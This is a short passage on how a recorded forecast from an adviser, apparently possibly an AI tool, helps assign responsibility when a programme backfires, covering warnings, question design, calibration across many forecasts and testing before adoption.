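The recorded forecast helps establish what went wrong. If the adviser gave a clear warning, the person who approved the programme should explain why they went ahead. If nobody asked about the outcome that got worse, the fault may lie with whoever wrote the questions. If the adviser put the risk at 5 percent and the programme backfired, there may have been no mistake. But if five of 20 programmes with that forecast backfired, the department should stop relying on those forecasts. Whoever chose the adviser should also explain what testing they did before using it.
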